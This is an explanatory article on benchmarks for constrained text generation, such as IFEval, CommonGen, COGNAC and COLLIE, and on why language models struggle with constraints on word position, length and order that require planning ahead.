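# Benchmarks for constrained text generation, and why language models fail at constraints that need planning

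## What constrained text generation is and how it is tested

Constrained text generation is the task of writing text that meets stated requirements, called constraints, such as using certain words or having an exact length. Researchers study the task for its practical uses and as a test of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. It is a convenient test because a text either meets a constraint or does not, and people rarely disagree about, for example, whether a sentence has ten words.

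The wider field is called controllable text generation. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides it into hard control, over a text's structure and vocabulary, and soft control, over its sentiment, style or topic. *LsrIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow logically structured instructions, defines hard constraints as those a rule can check, such as keywords, lengths, formats, and fixed openings and endings. Constrained text generation in the narrow sense deals with hard constraints.

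Users often set such constraints, as when they ask for an abstract under 250 words or a product description that mentions three features. The stakes are often higher for developers, because another program reads the model's output. If that program expects JSON, a common format for exchanging data, a single sentence before the data can make the whole reply unusable. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, lists output formats, safety boundaries and domain-specific protocols among the things a deployed model may have to respect in a single response.

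### How a language model writes

A token is the unit a model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), an early model for controllable writing, used a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, which held most common words whole and included pieces for assembling rare ones. Most models since have had smaller vocabularies and so split more words. Writing in tokens makes some constraints harder than they look. For example, a request for exactly 82 characters is hard because the model writes in tokens, not characters.

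Autoregressive generation means producing text one token at a time, each chosen from the text so far. In symbols, the probability of a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ written in answer to a request C is

p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, C).

The request appears in every factor, so the model can take the demand for a particular last word into account from the first token on. Later tokens do not appear because they do not exist yet, and in ordinary use the model cannot change a token it has already written. Always taking the most probable next token therefore "risks making locally optimal decisions which are actually globally sub-optimal" (Hokamp and Liu, 2017, *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*). Perfect probabilities would already account for what has to come later, and much of the research on constraints bears on how far the probabilities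 of real models do so.

A model trained only to predict text responds to a request by continuing the text. Instruction tuning is further training that gets the model to carry out the request. The best-known early account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how researchers collected human comparisons between a model's outputs and used those preferences as a reward signal to adjust OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper lists several improvements, including that the adjusted models "more reliably follow explicit constraints in the instruction".

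A reasoning model is trained to write out its working, often hidden from the user, before its final answer. It generates this working autoregressively too, but the working does not count as part of the answer. The model can draft a sentence there, number the words, find one too many and try again. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, describe this as a chance to strategize about how to satisfy the constraints, and consider it most useful where they are hard to satisfy, as in formal mathematical proofs. When the model starts its answer, the preceding text may already include a complete draft.

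### Three kinds of constraint

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that builds its constraints from a small grammar. One of its requests is to write a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math". This request contains three kinds of constraint.

| Part of the request | Kind |
|---|---|
| The words "soft", "beach" and "math" appear | Lexical |
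| There are exactly ten words, and the three given words stand in places three, seven and ten | Structural |
| Whatever comes before "beach" and "math" has to lead up to them | Planning |

A lexical constraint requires certain words to appear or not to appear. A required word that is still missing can be added later, but a forbidden word breaks the constraint permanently as soon as it is written. *NEUROLOGIC DECODING* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) builds this difference into its method for enforcing such constraints. A structural constraint governs counts, lengths, order or format. A planning constraint is one that early word choices can make impossible or awkward to meet later. Planning constraints overlap with the other two kinds because they are defined by the order of writing, not by what is required. For example, a fixed last word is a structural constraint that is also a planning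 constraint for anyone who writes from left to right.

Suppose a writer begins "I like soft sand because the beach is good". The sentence reads well, and "soft" and "beach" are where they should be. But nine words are gone, and the tenth has to be "math". The writer can finish naturally:

> I like soft sand because the beach is good for math.

That has eleven words, with "for" in tenth place, and it fails. Or the writer can put "math" straight after "good", which satisfies every count and makes no sense. The trouble started at "is good", or perhaps as early as "because", at a point where nothing had yet gone wrong by any rule. A successful attempt has to leave a gap of the right size and shape:

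> In the soft light of the beach we studied math.

The two words between "beach" and "math" are a subject and a verb that can take "math" as its object. Yao and colleagues also include an easier version of the request, which asks only that the three words appear somewhere in a sentence. Many sentences satisfy this version, such as "We did math on the soft sand of the beach", because a writer can use each word wherever it fits.

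In research on language models, "planning" usually refers to choosing actions in a world rather than words in a text. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks such as stacking blocks, routing packages and doing household chores. In one of its problems, an agent has to reach a red ball, and constraints that include never unlocking a green door lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. TravelPlanner and Natural Plan are other benchmarks of this type. The model answers with a list of steps, which is judged on whether the steps would work, and the wording matters only in that a program must be able to read it. In constrained text generation, the wording is the whole task, and an early choice can only restrict later words. Models may be good at one sort of planning and poor at the other, so scores on tasks such as block stacking are weak evidence of how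 well a model can plan for a word that comes later in a text.

### Checkers and judges

A checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a text meets a constraint. For the beach sentence, it splits the text into words, counts them and compares three of them with the words in the request. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark of requests that a checker can test. They call these requests verifiable instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of words, a ban on commas and an exact closing phrase. They left out requests like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

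A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Judges can handle requests that no simple rule captures. For example, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports results with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as judge on a list of constraints that includes "use positive language". But the grade depends on the judge being right, as Zhou and colleagues object. They also object that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Vasileva adds that a judge may have the same trouble with a long list of constraints as the model it is grading, so its grades would be least reliable on the prompts where models fail most. Checkers give the same result every time, but that result can be wrong, for instance because of stray formatting marks. They also test only what their rules cover, so the nonsense ending "the beach is good math" passes.

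### The scores

Most of the benchmarks report one or more of three numbers. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints met, averaged over all prompts. The all-constraints rate is the share of prompts on which every constraint is met. The beach request has four constraints, one for the length and one for each fixed position. The eleven-word attempt above gets "soft" and "beach" right but misses the other two, while the ten-word attempt meets all four. If these were a model's answers to two prompts, its per-constraint rate would be 75% (six of eight constraints) and its all-constraints rate would be 50% (one of two prompts).

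Vasileva writes the two measures as formulas. With m prompts of k constraints each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if not. Then

per-constraint rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-constraints rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The first formula counts the constraints that were met, while the second multiplies the scores within each prompt, so a prompt scores zero if it fails any constraint. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets every constraint in about 66% of prompts with four constraints (0.9⁴) and about 35% of prompts with ten.

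The same model can score quite differently on the two rates. On IFEval in late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed all of them on only 76.9% of the prompts. The gap is modest because each prompt had no more than three instructions. Zhou and colleagues call these rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while Vasileva calls them marginal and strict satisfaction rates. Vasileva regards the strict rate as the one that matters in deployment, where all the constraints have to hold together. That is right for a program that requires valid input, but the per-constraint rate is the better guide for a person who asked for 200 words and may be happy with 204.

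Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers meets the constraints. A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same request gives different answers on different tries. The measure became standard in tests of computer code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones and computing

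pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over problems. Say a model gives four answers to the beach request and one of them succeeds. Pass@1 is 25%. There are six ways to pick two answers from the four, and three of those pairs contain the good one, so pass@2 is 50%.

More tries can help a lot. The programming model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They point out that a high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. For code, the tests needed to do this are often missing in practice. A developer who wants a ten-word sentence has an easier time, because the checker that scores the benchmark can also reject the failures. But pass@20 does not measure the chance that a single answer will be right, which is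 what matters to someone who sends a chatbot one request.

### From control codes to plain instructions

Before models could follow written requests, researchers controlled them by other means. Keskar and colleagues trained their model on text that began with labels, called control codes, that named the source or type of the text. A user could then put a code before a prompt to control how the model continued it. The model continued "A knife" with "handle pulled through the open hole in the front" after the code for horror stories, and with "is a tool and this one does the job well" after the code for product reviews.

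Training with codes meant fixing the list of codes in advance. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by leaving an existing model, GPT-2, unchanged and attaching a very small classifier, for example one for positive or negative sentiment. At each step, the classifier's signal shifts the model's internal state towards text with the desired quality. When steered towards negative sentiment, the model began a passage about the potato by calling it "a pretty bad idea". Both methods can set a tone or a subject, but neither offers a way to ask for "math" as the tenth word.

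Work on required words had begun earlier, in machine translation, where a customer may insist on certain technical terms. Hokamp and Liu's method changes the search for an output without changing the model. Ordinary beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step. Their grid beam search keeps a separate handful for each number of required tokens already used, so a partial sentence isn't dropped in favor of a more probable one that has used fewer of them. The final output is chosen only from sentences that contain all the required tokens. With term lists extracted automatically from software manuals and similar text, translations into German and French improved by about 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and translations into Portuguese improved by almost 14.

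This guarantees that the words appear, but not that they are well placed. Papay and Klinger show that grid beam search tends to use the common required words first and leave the rare ones to the end, because it ranks partial sentences by the probability of what they already contain and doesn't account for how hard the remaining words will be to fit in.

Lu and colleagues extended the approach to forbidden words and to alternatives such as "beef" or "steak". They also found evidence that more training examples would not remove the need for special search. A GPT-2 model trained on hundreds of thousands of recipes still added ingredients that were not on the given list.

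Instruction tuning let users simply state the constraint. *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (2023) put five kinds of constraint (on words, syntax, meaning, style and length) into written instructions and trained a model on them. The model satisfied the constraints about as often as the older methods it was compared with, the slowest of which took nearly fifty times as long to run. But a model may still ignore an instruction, miscount, or begin a text that it cannot finish within the constraint, so its failure rate has to be measured. By 2023, according to Yao and colleagues, instruction tuning had improved control so much that the existing datasets could no longer fully assess the strongest models.

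## CommonGen and other fixed datasets of required words

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is a widely used dataset for testing whether a model can fit given words into a sensible sentence. The model gets three to five common nouns and verbs, called concepts, and has to write one simple sentence about an everyday scene that uses all of them. The words may appear in any order and any inflection, so "throws" and "thrown" both count for "throw". For dog, frisbee, catch and throw, a good answer is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it".

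CommonGen uses required words mainly to test common sense. It targets two abilities, relational reasoning and compositional generalization. Relational reasoning is working out how the concepts go together in real life, for instance that people throw frisbees and dogs catch them. Compositional generalization is using familiar concepts in combinations that were not in the training examples.

### How the dataset was built

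A random set such as apple, fold and rope may not belong to any everyday scene. Lin and colleagues therefore took their sets from captions of photographs and video clips, in which the words had already occurred together. Sampling the most frequent sets gave a skewed collection, so they scored each candidate set x by

score(x) = |S(x)| × (distinct words in S(x) ÷ all words in S(x)) × ρ(x),

where S(x) is the group of captions that contain every concept in x. The middle term favors sets whose captions describe varied scenes. The last term, ρ(x), is the total number of sets divided by the number that contain x's most common concept, so it marks down sets built around a very common word.

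CommonGen contains 35,141 concept sets with 77,449 sentences, or 79,051 after the researchers added a fifth reference sentence for each test concept set. The training sentences are the original captions. Crowd workers wrote new sentences for the 993 development and 1,497 test concept sets, partly because models might already have seen the captions. The workers also had to state the everyday facts they had relied on, such as that a squeegee is a tool for cleaning windows. The researchers disqualified 171 workers for poor work, but some weak sentences remain. One reference for cow, horse, lasso and ride begins "When those men ride a horse for the first time" and is not a complete sentence.

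Each concept set in CommonGen's test data has four or five concepts, and no two of them appear together in any concept set in the training data. One test set is pear, basket, pick, put and tree. "Pear" never appears in the training data, and "pick" never appears there with "basket". This was a real test for models that learned the task from CommonGen's training sentences, but it is a much weaker one for a large language model following a written instruction, which has probably read about people picking fruit into baskets many times.

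### Scoring a sentence for sense

Coverage is the average percentage of the given concepts that appear in the output, so it is a per-constraint rate. It does not account for meaning, so "A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" has full coverage.

To score plausibility, Lin and colleagues compare the output with the human sentences. BLEU and similar measures count shared runs of words. CIDEr, which comes from research on image captions, also does this but gives less weight to runs that are common across the whole collection. SPICE, another captioning measure, turns each sentence into a set of facts about the scene. If P is the share of the output's facts that the references also contain, and R is the share of the references' facts that the output contains, the score is

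SPICE = 2PR / (P + R).

The following simplified calculation for two outputs uses only one reference, "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it." The reference contains five facts: there is a man, there is a dog, there is a frisbee, the man throws the frisbee, and the dog catches it.

| Output | Coverage | Two-word runs found in the reference | Simplified SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it | 4 of 4 | 5 of 9 | 60% |
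| The dog catches the frisbee that a girl throws | 4 of 4 | 1 of 8 | 60% |

The absurd sentence scores higher on word overlap and the same on SPICE, because the sensible one has a girl where the reference has a man. Adding a second reference, "A girl throws a frisbee and her dog catches it", brings the total to seven facts across the two references. The sensible sentence matches five of them and its SPICE score rises to 83%, while the absurd one still matches three and drops to 50%. More references therefore make the score fairer, but they also prevent any ordinary sentence from reaching 100%, since none mentions everything that several writers thought of.

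Lin and colleagues calculated the human score by scoring each human sentence against the others, so it measures how much people agree on a scene and is not an upper limit on quality.

SPICE scores agreed fairly well with human judgments at the time. Five graduate students ranked the outputs of six models on 100 concept sets by plausibility, and SPICE's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with theirs. However, six models is a small sample, and all of them were trained on the same captions.

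### From T5 to GPT-4

The original results show how far coverage and sense can come apart.

| Writer | Coverage | SPICE | Ranked first by the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstLeven | 94.5% | 20.1 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 79.1% | 23.6 | 21.5% |
| BART | 97.4% | 28.0 | 26.3% |
| T5-Large | 95.3% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| People | 99.3% | 52.4 | – |

ConstLeven is a small model that revises its sentence in rounds, with the required words built into the process. It used far more of the required words than GPT-2, but the students almost never preferred it. The larger models also wrote nonsense. Given the words cow, horse, lasso and ride, Microsoft's UniLM-v2 used all four in "A horse rides a cow with a lasso on it".

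Progress on this version of the test was slow. The best SPICE score on USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard* is 34.6, from June 2022. A version of NeuroLogic decoding scored 30.1.

Results changed with the arrival of chat models. Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, gave the test sets to several models with a plain instruction and no training examples. GPT-4 used every keyword in 97.3% of its sentences, and its coverage was 99.3%, matching the human figure. Some misses were trivial. For example, when asked to use pile, fall, ground, jump and snow, GPT-4 wrote "snowfall" but left out "fall" as a separate word.

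On BLEU, however, GPT-4 scored only 16.5, about half of what T5-Large had scored after training on the captions. Falcon-7B, an open model that used all the keywords in just 55% of its sentences, scored 15.9, so BLEU is not much use for comparing the two. Chen and Wan conclude that overlap with references is a poor way to score a task with so many good answers. Overlap made some sense for models trained to imitate captions, but a good sentence from a chat model need not resemble a caption.

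The smaller open models missed more words. Llama-2-13B-Chat used all the required words in 84% of its sentences and Vicuna-7B in 73%. Chen and Wan suspected that these models gave the keywords too little weight in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, so they increased that weight. The success rate rose from 82% to 89% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 80% to 89% for Mistral-7B. Since the change only made the keywords more prominent, at least some of the misses probably had more to do with overlooked keywords than with bad planning.

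The Allen Institute for AI's *CommonGen-Lite*, a version with 400 concept sets, replaced the overlap scores with a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares each output with a human sentence and picks the more natural one or declares a tie. The overall score multiplies three rates: how often the output contains all the concepts, how often it uses them all as the right part of speech, and how often it wins or ties. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, these rates were 97.4%, 91.8% and 50.4%, for an overall score of 45.1%. A set of human sentences that won half its comparisons would score 48.6%.

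By this measure GPT-4 wrote about as well as the crowd workers. Ties count in the model's favor, which raises its score slightly, and the judge belongs to the same family as the two top-scoring models. The word checks can also be wrong. Given "demonstrate", "machine", "sew" and "use", Yi-34B wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine." The judge preferred this to the human sentence, but the checker rejected it, probably because it treated "sewing" as part of a noun. The project's code was last changed in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' software index *awesome-llama*, and the leaderboard has no reasoning models.

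### Longer lists

With coverage this close to the human level, adding words was an obvious way to make the test harder. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced CommonGen-Hard in *Self-Refine*, giving the model 20 to 30 concepts. They used it to test a method in which the model writes a draft, lists the concepts it missed and revises, for up to four rounds. ChatGPT's coverage score rose from 44% to 67%, and GPT-4's from 15% to 45%.

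GPT-4's first-draft score looks strange next to ChatGPT's, and the prompt had a flaw. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that it never clearly asked for all the concepts. That requirement appeared only in the feedback. They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and got 53% on the first draft and 61% after revision. When they asked for a paragraph that included all of the concepts, the first draft scored 82%, and revision lowered that to 75%. So most of the apparent failure came from the wording of the prompt. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024) later reported 98.5% for GPT-4 with the same revision method.

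Madaan and colleagues scored this task only on coverage of the required words, so a model can score well by adding one phrase after another. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) gives an example that grew longer with each round of revision, in which "the uniformed motorcycle owner performed a quick tricep kiss" on a dance floor and then stopped to listen to a report.

That option is always available when the words can appear in any order and the text has no length limit. Thirty words are harder to keep track of than four, but early word choices still rule out very little. *THOUGHTSCULPT* offers some support for this view. Its more exploratory search through drafts did no better than a simpler one on CommonGen-Hard, which the paper attributes to the abundance of good solutions.

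### Concepts to avoid

*Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced COGNAC, a dataset that tests whether models can avoid whole categories of things. Each prompt gives a topic, three example sentences and something to avoid. In one prompt, the examples include two prime ministers, and the model is asked for more sentences about citizens of the United Kingdom, but without any politicians. GPT-3 responded with another prime minister, Lord Melbourne.

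The topics and bans come from two databases. WordNet, which arranges words by meaning, supplies 3,073 pairs such as "talk about motor vehicles but not cars". Wikidata, which stores facts about people and things, supplies 540. To make the Wikidata prompts harder, the researchers banned the category that GPT-2 XL was most likely to write about. The checker searches the output for any name that the database lists under the topic or the ban.

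An answer succeeds if it stays on topic and avoids the ban. GPT-3 succeeded on 22% of the WordNet prompts and 20% of the Wikidata ones. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 49% and 42%. The checker may have wrongly failed some answers, since it counts an answer about someone missing from the database as off topic. Even a system guided by direct access to Wikidata succeeded on only 73% of the development prompts, although it broke the ban in 0.4% of cases.

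COGNAC is harder than CommonGen mainly because of the knowledge it requires. The model must recognize Melbourne as a politician before writing the name. This requires looking ahead a few words at most, since the model could name any other Briton instead and the rest of the sentence is unconstrained.

### Words in a required order

Planning matters more when the word order is fixed. Chen and Wan also asked models for sentences in which one given word came before another. GPT-4 succeeded 92% of the time, while the open models succeeded between 45% and 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-4's success rate dropped to 72% when a word had to appear in a particular sentence of a story, and to 51% when a sentence had to have an exact number of words. These requests used different words from CommonGen's and also involved counting, so the gap between these scores and the 97% on keywords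 could have several causes.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*. They put each of 192 four-word sets from CommonGen-Lite into all 24 possible orders, so the required words in each set stayed the same while their order changed. They then asked 36 models to use the words "in the specified order", with six wordings of the instruction, for a total of 27,648 prompts.

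| Model | Coverage in any order | Coverage in the required order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98.9% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 34.1% |

The instruction did affect these models' output. Without the phrase about order, GPT-4o's sentences happened to follow the given order 23% of the time, and adding the phrase more than doubled that score. Some weaker models did seem to ignore it. Under at least one wording of the instruction, Gemma-2-2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for every arrangement of dock, dog, jump and water. A model that always did this would be right for one of the 24 possible orders.

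The task can always be solved, at least technically, because "My favorite words are A, B, C, and D" fits any four words in any order. Sakai and colleagues put a sentence of this form into the prompt as an example. Llama-3.1-405B's score rose to 88%, but GPT-4o gained less than three points and most models did worse than before. Many still wrote natural sentences without following the required order.

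One of Llama-3.1-405B's failures shows how a fixed word order makes the task harder. The model had to use number, wear, shirt and run in that order. It wrote "The large number on the back of my shirt seemed to motivate me" and finished with running faster. The sentence reads well but omits "wear". In the original CommonGen task, the model could still have added the word at the end. Here "wear" had to come between "number" and "shirt", as in "The large number I wear on my shirt", so the model could no longer meet the constraint once it had written "shirt". Sakai and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

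## COLLIE and tests built from a grammar of constraints

CommonGen and COGNAC each test one type of request, so each loses its value once models can handle that type. Yao and colleagues at Princeton University built COLLIE so that researchers could keep writing harder tests. It consists of a small formal language for stating constraints, software that turns ordinary texts into test prompts, and COLLIE-v1, a dataset made with both. The group ran its experiments in July 2023 and published the paper in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

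### The grammar

COLLIE's formal language is a grammar, a short set of rules for building larger expressions from smaller ones. Constraints apply to different levels of a text, and many concern either how often something occurs or where it appears. COLLIE therefore has five levels (character, word, sentence, paragraph and passage) and two basic types of constraint.

A count constraint compares a number of occurrences with a target, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. For example,

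count(text, word, "happy") ≤ 3

means that the text uses the word "happy" no more than three times. A count above zero makes a word compulsory, and a count of zero bans it. The last item in the brackets can also be a level, so count(text, character, sentence) = 50 means that every sentence has exactly 50 characters.

A position constraint picks out a numbered place and gives the string that must, or must not, stand there:

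pos(text, word, 3) = "happy"

Negative numbers count from the end, so pos(text, word, −1) is the last word.

Researchers can join any number of these constraints with "and" and "or". A full specification also gives the level of the text that the model has to write. The request for a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed places becomes

```
level(text) = sentence
and count(text, word, sentence) = 10
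and pos(text, word, 3) = "soft"
and pos(text, word, 7) = "beach"
and pos(text, word, 10) = "math"
```

A constraint can also apply to part of a text, and the way to pick out a part is to put one position inside another. In pos(pos(text, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1), the inner expression selects the third paragraph and the outer one takes its last sentence. One prompt in COLLIE-v1 asks for a paragraph of exactly three sentences that end in "hospital", "house" and "quiet". In the grammar, this is

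```
level(text) = paragraph
and count(text, sentence, paragraph) = 3
and pos(pos(text, sentence, 1), word, −1) = "hospital"
and pos(pos(text, sentence, 2), word, −1) = "house"
and pos(pos(text, sentence, 3), word, −1) = "quiet"
```

A program can check any constraint written in this grammar, but the grammar can't express many requests, such as a cheerful tone or a rhyme. It also can't directly require one word to come before another, a constraint Sakai and colleagues used, because a position constraint compares one numbered place with one fixed string. Researchers can add new types of constraint if they supply a way to check them. Yao and colleagues did this for parts of speech, so a prompt can ask for a verb as the third word, but the result then depends on a tagging program that may mislabel a word. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a later benchmark for requests about wording, has a similar grammar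 that breaks each instruction into a procedure, a relation and a value.

### From a text to a prompt

Making a prompt takes four steps, and only the first needs human work. In that step, a researcher specifies a structure, which is a constraint with its values left blank, such as "a sentence with x words in which the 4th, 8th and 11th words are a, b and c".

A program then searches real texts for values. One news article in the collection contained the sentence "Ireland Manager, Noel McNamara says his players are looking forward to the challenge." The sentence has 13 words, and the three places hold "McNamara", "are" and "to", so those become the values.

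In the third step, the software translates the constraint into English by rule. It begins with "Please generate a sentence" and adds an item for each basic constraint, here the length and the three fixed words. Automatic translation makes the instruction match the formula, which is easy to get wrong by hand. In the paper's own list of examples, one instruction asks for words of "less than six characters", but the formula next to it allows six.

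The model receives the instruction but not the sentence it came from. Finally, a checker compares the answer with the specification. COLLIE's success rate is the share of answers that satisfy every part of the specification.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the process with a request for a sentence of at most ten words in which "mankind" is third from the end. The source sentence was "The only thing that will redeem mankind is cooperation." GPT-3.5 answered "United we stand, humanity can overcome any challenge for the betterment of mankind", which has 13 words and puts "mankind" last.

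### Why the values come from real texts

Values picked at random can make a request impossible, such as one for a grammatical two-word sentence that begins with "The", or absurd, such as one for a sentence of 1,928 words. Taking the values from an existing text avoids both problems, because that text is itself a natural solution. A model's failure then cannot be blamed on an impossible task.

Other benchmarks use different methods to avoid prompts that can't be satisfied. Vasileva uses rules to detect contradictions, and rejects a prompt if, say, its minimum sentence length exceeds the maximum it sets for short sentences. Such rules remove the conflicts that somebody thought of, but they don't supply a text that satisfies the prompt. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with many constraints, keeps a task only if a strong model can satisfy every constraint in it. This shows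 that an answer exists, but it removes every task that model can't solve. COLLIE's method can produce tasks that no current model solves, but it can only produce constraints that some existing text happens to meet, so it would rarely yield a task that asks for a paragraph without the letter "e".

The guarantee also depends on how the program counts words, which can differ from how a reader would. One prompt requires exactly 12 words, with "live" fourth, "he" eighth and "done" eleventh. It comes from a news quotation, "Hopefully I can live up to what he's done", which most people would say has nine words. The numbers fit only if "he's" counts as three units ("he", the apostrophe and "s") and the closing quotation mark counts as another. The prompt still has a solution by the ordinary count, for example "People who still live nearby remember everything he had ever done there." But that solution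 did not come from the extraction, and a model that wrote the original sentence without its closing quotation mark would fail.

### The dataset

COLLIE-v1 draws on English Wikipedia, news articles from 2017 to 2019, and Project Gutenberg, a library of books out of copyright in the United States. From each source, Yao and colleagues sampled 300 documents and took up to 100 sets of values for each structure. Values for single words came from an English word list. Automatic filters removed captions, copyright notices, web addresses and similar material, and the researchers filtered texts by hand for three of the structures.

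Some odd constraints got through the filtering. One prompt requires four paragraphs whose last sentences are "T. CAMPBELL", "A. POPE", "J. BEATTIE" and "A. COLES", because the source was a book of poetry quotations with the poet's name after each. Another, drawn from a weather forecast, requires three paragraphs that all end in "Light winds". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering is imperfect and may leave some constraints unnatural.

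The dataset has 2,080 instances but only 1,435 different prompts, since two texts can give the same values. For example, "decaffeinated" and "andouillettes" both lead to a request for a word with at least 13 characters. The paper's main text and Yao and colleagues' project page give the total as 2,080. The paper's conclusion and the abstract in one index of conference papers give 1,132, which is probably from an earlier version of the dataset.

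The instances belong to 13 structures, all of which join their parts with "and". The table gives a simplified example of each, with the results from July 2023.

| Level | Example | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | At least 15 letters | Easy for most models |
| Word | Ten letters, with the 1st, 3rd and 9th fixed | Hard for all models |
| Word | At most ten letters, with the last one fixed | Partly solved by GPT-4 only |
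| Sentence | Exactly 82 characters | Hard for all models |
| Sentence | Ten words, with the 3rd, 7th and 10th fixed | Hard for all models |
| Sentence | At least 20 words, all of them short | – |
| Sentence | Three given words, anywhere | Easy for most models |
| Paragraph | Every sentence begins with a given word | Easy for most models |
| Paragraph | At least four sentences, without three common words | – |
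| Paragraph | Exactly four sentences of 10 to 15 words | Hard for all models |
| Paragraph | At least three sentences of at least 15 words | Partly solved by GPT-4 only |
| Paragraph | Two sentences with given last words | Partly solved by GPT-4 only |
| Passage | Two paragraphs with given last sentences | Partly solved by GPT-4 only |

"Partly solved" means a success rate between 40% and 70%. Yao and colleagues do not put the two structures marked with a dash in any of these groups.

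### The results of July 2023

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 met all the constraints in 50.9% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any model from outside OpenAI. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest score as 16.3%, for Alpaca-7B.

GPT-4's success rate varied widely around its average, and much of the variation was associated with the position of the constraint. GPT-4 succeeded every time when a prompt fixed the first word of each sentence, but only 40% to 60% of the time when a prompt fixed the last word, a task at which the other models hardly ever succeeded. All five models did poorly when a prompt fixed words or letters at arbitrary places, such as the third and seventh. Yao and colleagues call this the position effect and found it for letters, words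 and sentences.

The models were also better at counting the characters in a word than the characters in a sentence. Exact targets were harder than ranges, and ranges were much harder than a minimum or maximum. The request for a sentence of exactly 82 characters was among the hardest in the dataset, although it doesn't restrict the choice of words.

Yao and colleagues also conclude that combining constraints makes them considerably harder, but they support this with a loose comparison between a request for one long word and a request for a sentence of at least 20 short words. These tasks differ in more than the number of constraints, so the lower scores on the sentence task could have other causes.

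The models scored about the same on a given structure whether its values came from Wikipedia, the news or old books, so the form of the constraint mattered more than the particular words. Showing a model a worked example also made almost no difference. In a preliminary experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, GPT-4 scored 40.7% without an example and 39.4% with one, while GPT-3.5 went from 23.1% to 23.6%. The researchers infer that the models understood the requests but had trouble carrying them out. The test was limited, since it used a single fixed example for each structure, but the example would probably have helped more if misunderstanding were the main problem.

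COLLIE's checker did not require answers to be English. When a prompt constrained particular letters, GPT-3.5 tended to give real words that broke the constraint, while GPT-4 made up words such as "coordinasor" to come closer to meeting it. GPT-4 also often made up words when a prompt fixed only the last letter, so its partial success on that structure overstates how often it found a real word that fit.

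The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the coherence of passages from 1 to 10, and it rated its own about as highly as the human originals. Apart from the problem of a model grading itself, these ratings measure only coherence, so a passage that ignored the required endings could still score well.

### More tries and feedback

Yao and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt from GPT-4 and report a pass@20 above 63%, against 32% for GPT-3.5.

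That is a small gain for 19 extra tries. If GPT-4 had the same 50.9% chance of success on every prompt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.509)²⁰,

or more than 99.99%. GPT-4 must instead have succeeded reliably on some prompts and almost never on others. Random slips would not produce this pattern.

The researchers also gave the model feedback on its mistakes. Suppose a prompt asks for a word with exactly two v's and three i's. If the answer has three v's and four i's, the software generates a message that repeats the task and gives the actual counts, and the model tries again. GPT-4's success rate improved by 20% in the second round, then leveled off at 66%, even after three rounds of feedback. The 20% must be a relative increase, since a gain of 20 percentage points would have put the rate above 66%.

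Yao and colleagues say that 66% is comparable to GPT-4's pass@5. Four answers with feedback therefore did about as well as five without, so most of the improvement may have come from trying again. The comparison also suggests that "above 63%" understates pass@20, which cannot be lower than pass@5 on the same prompts.

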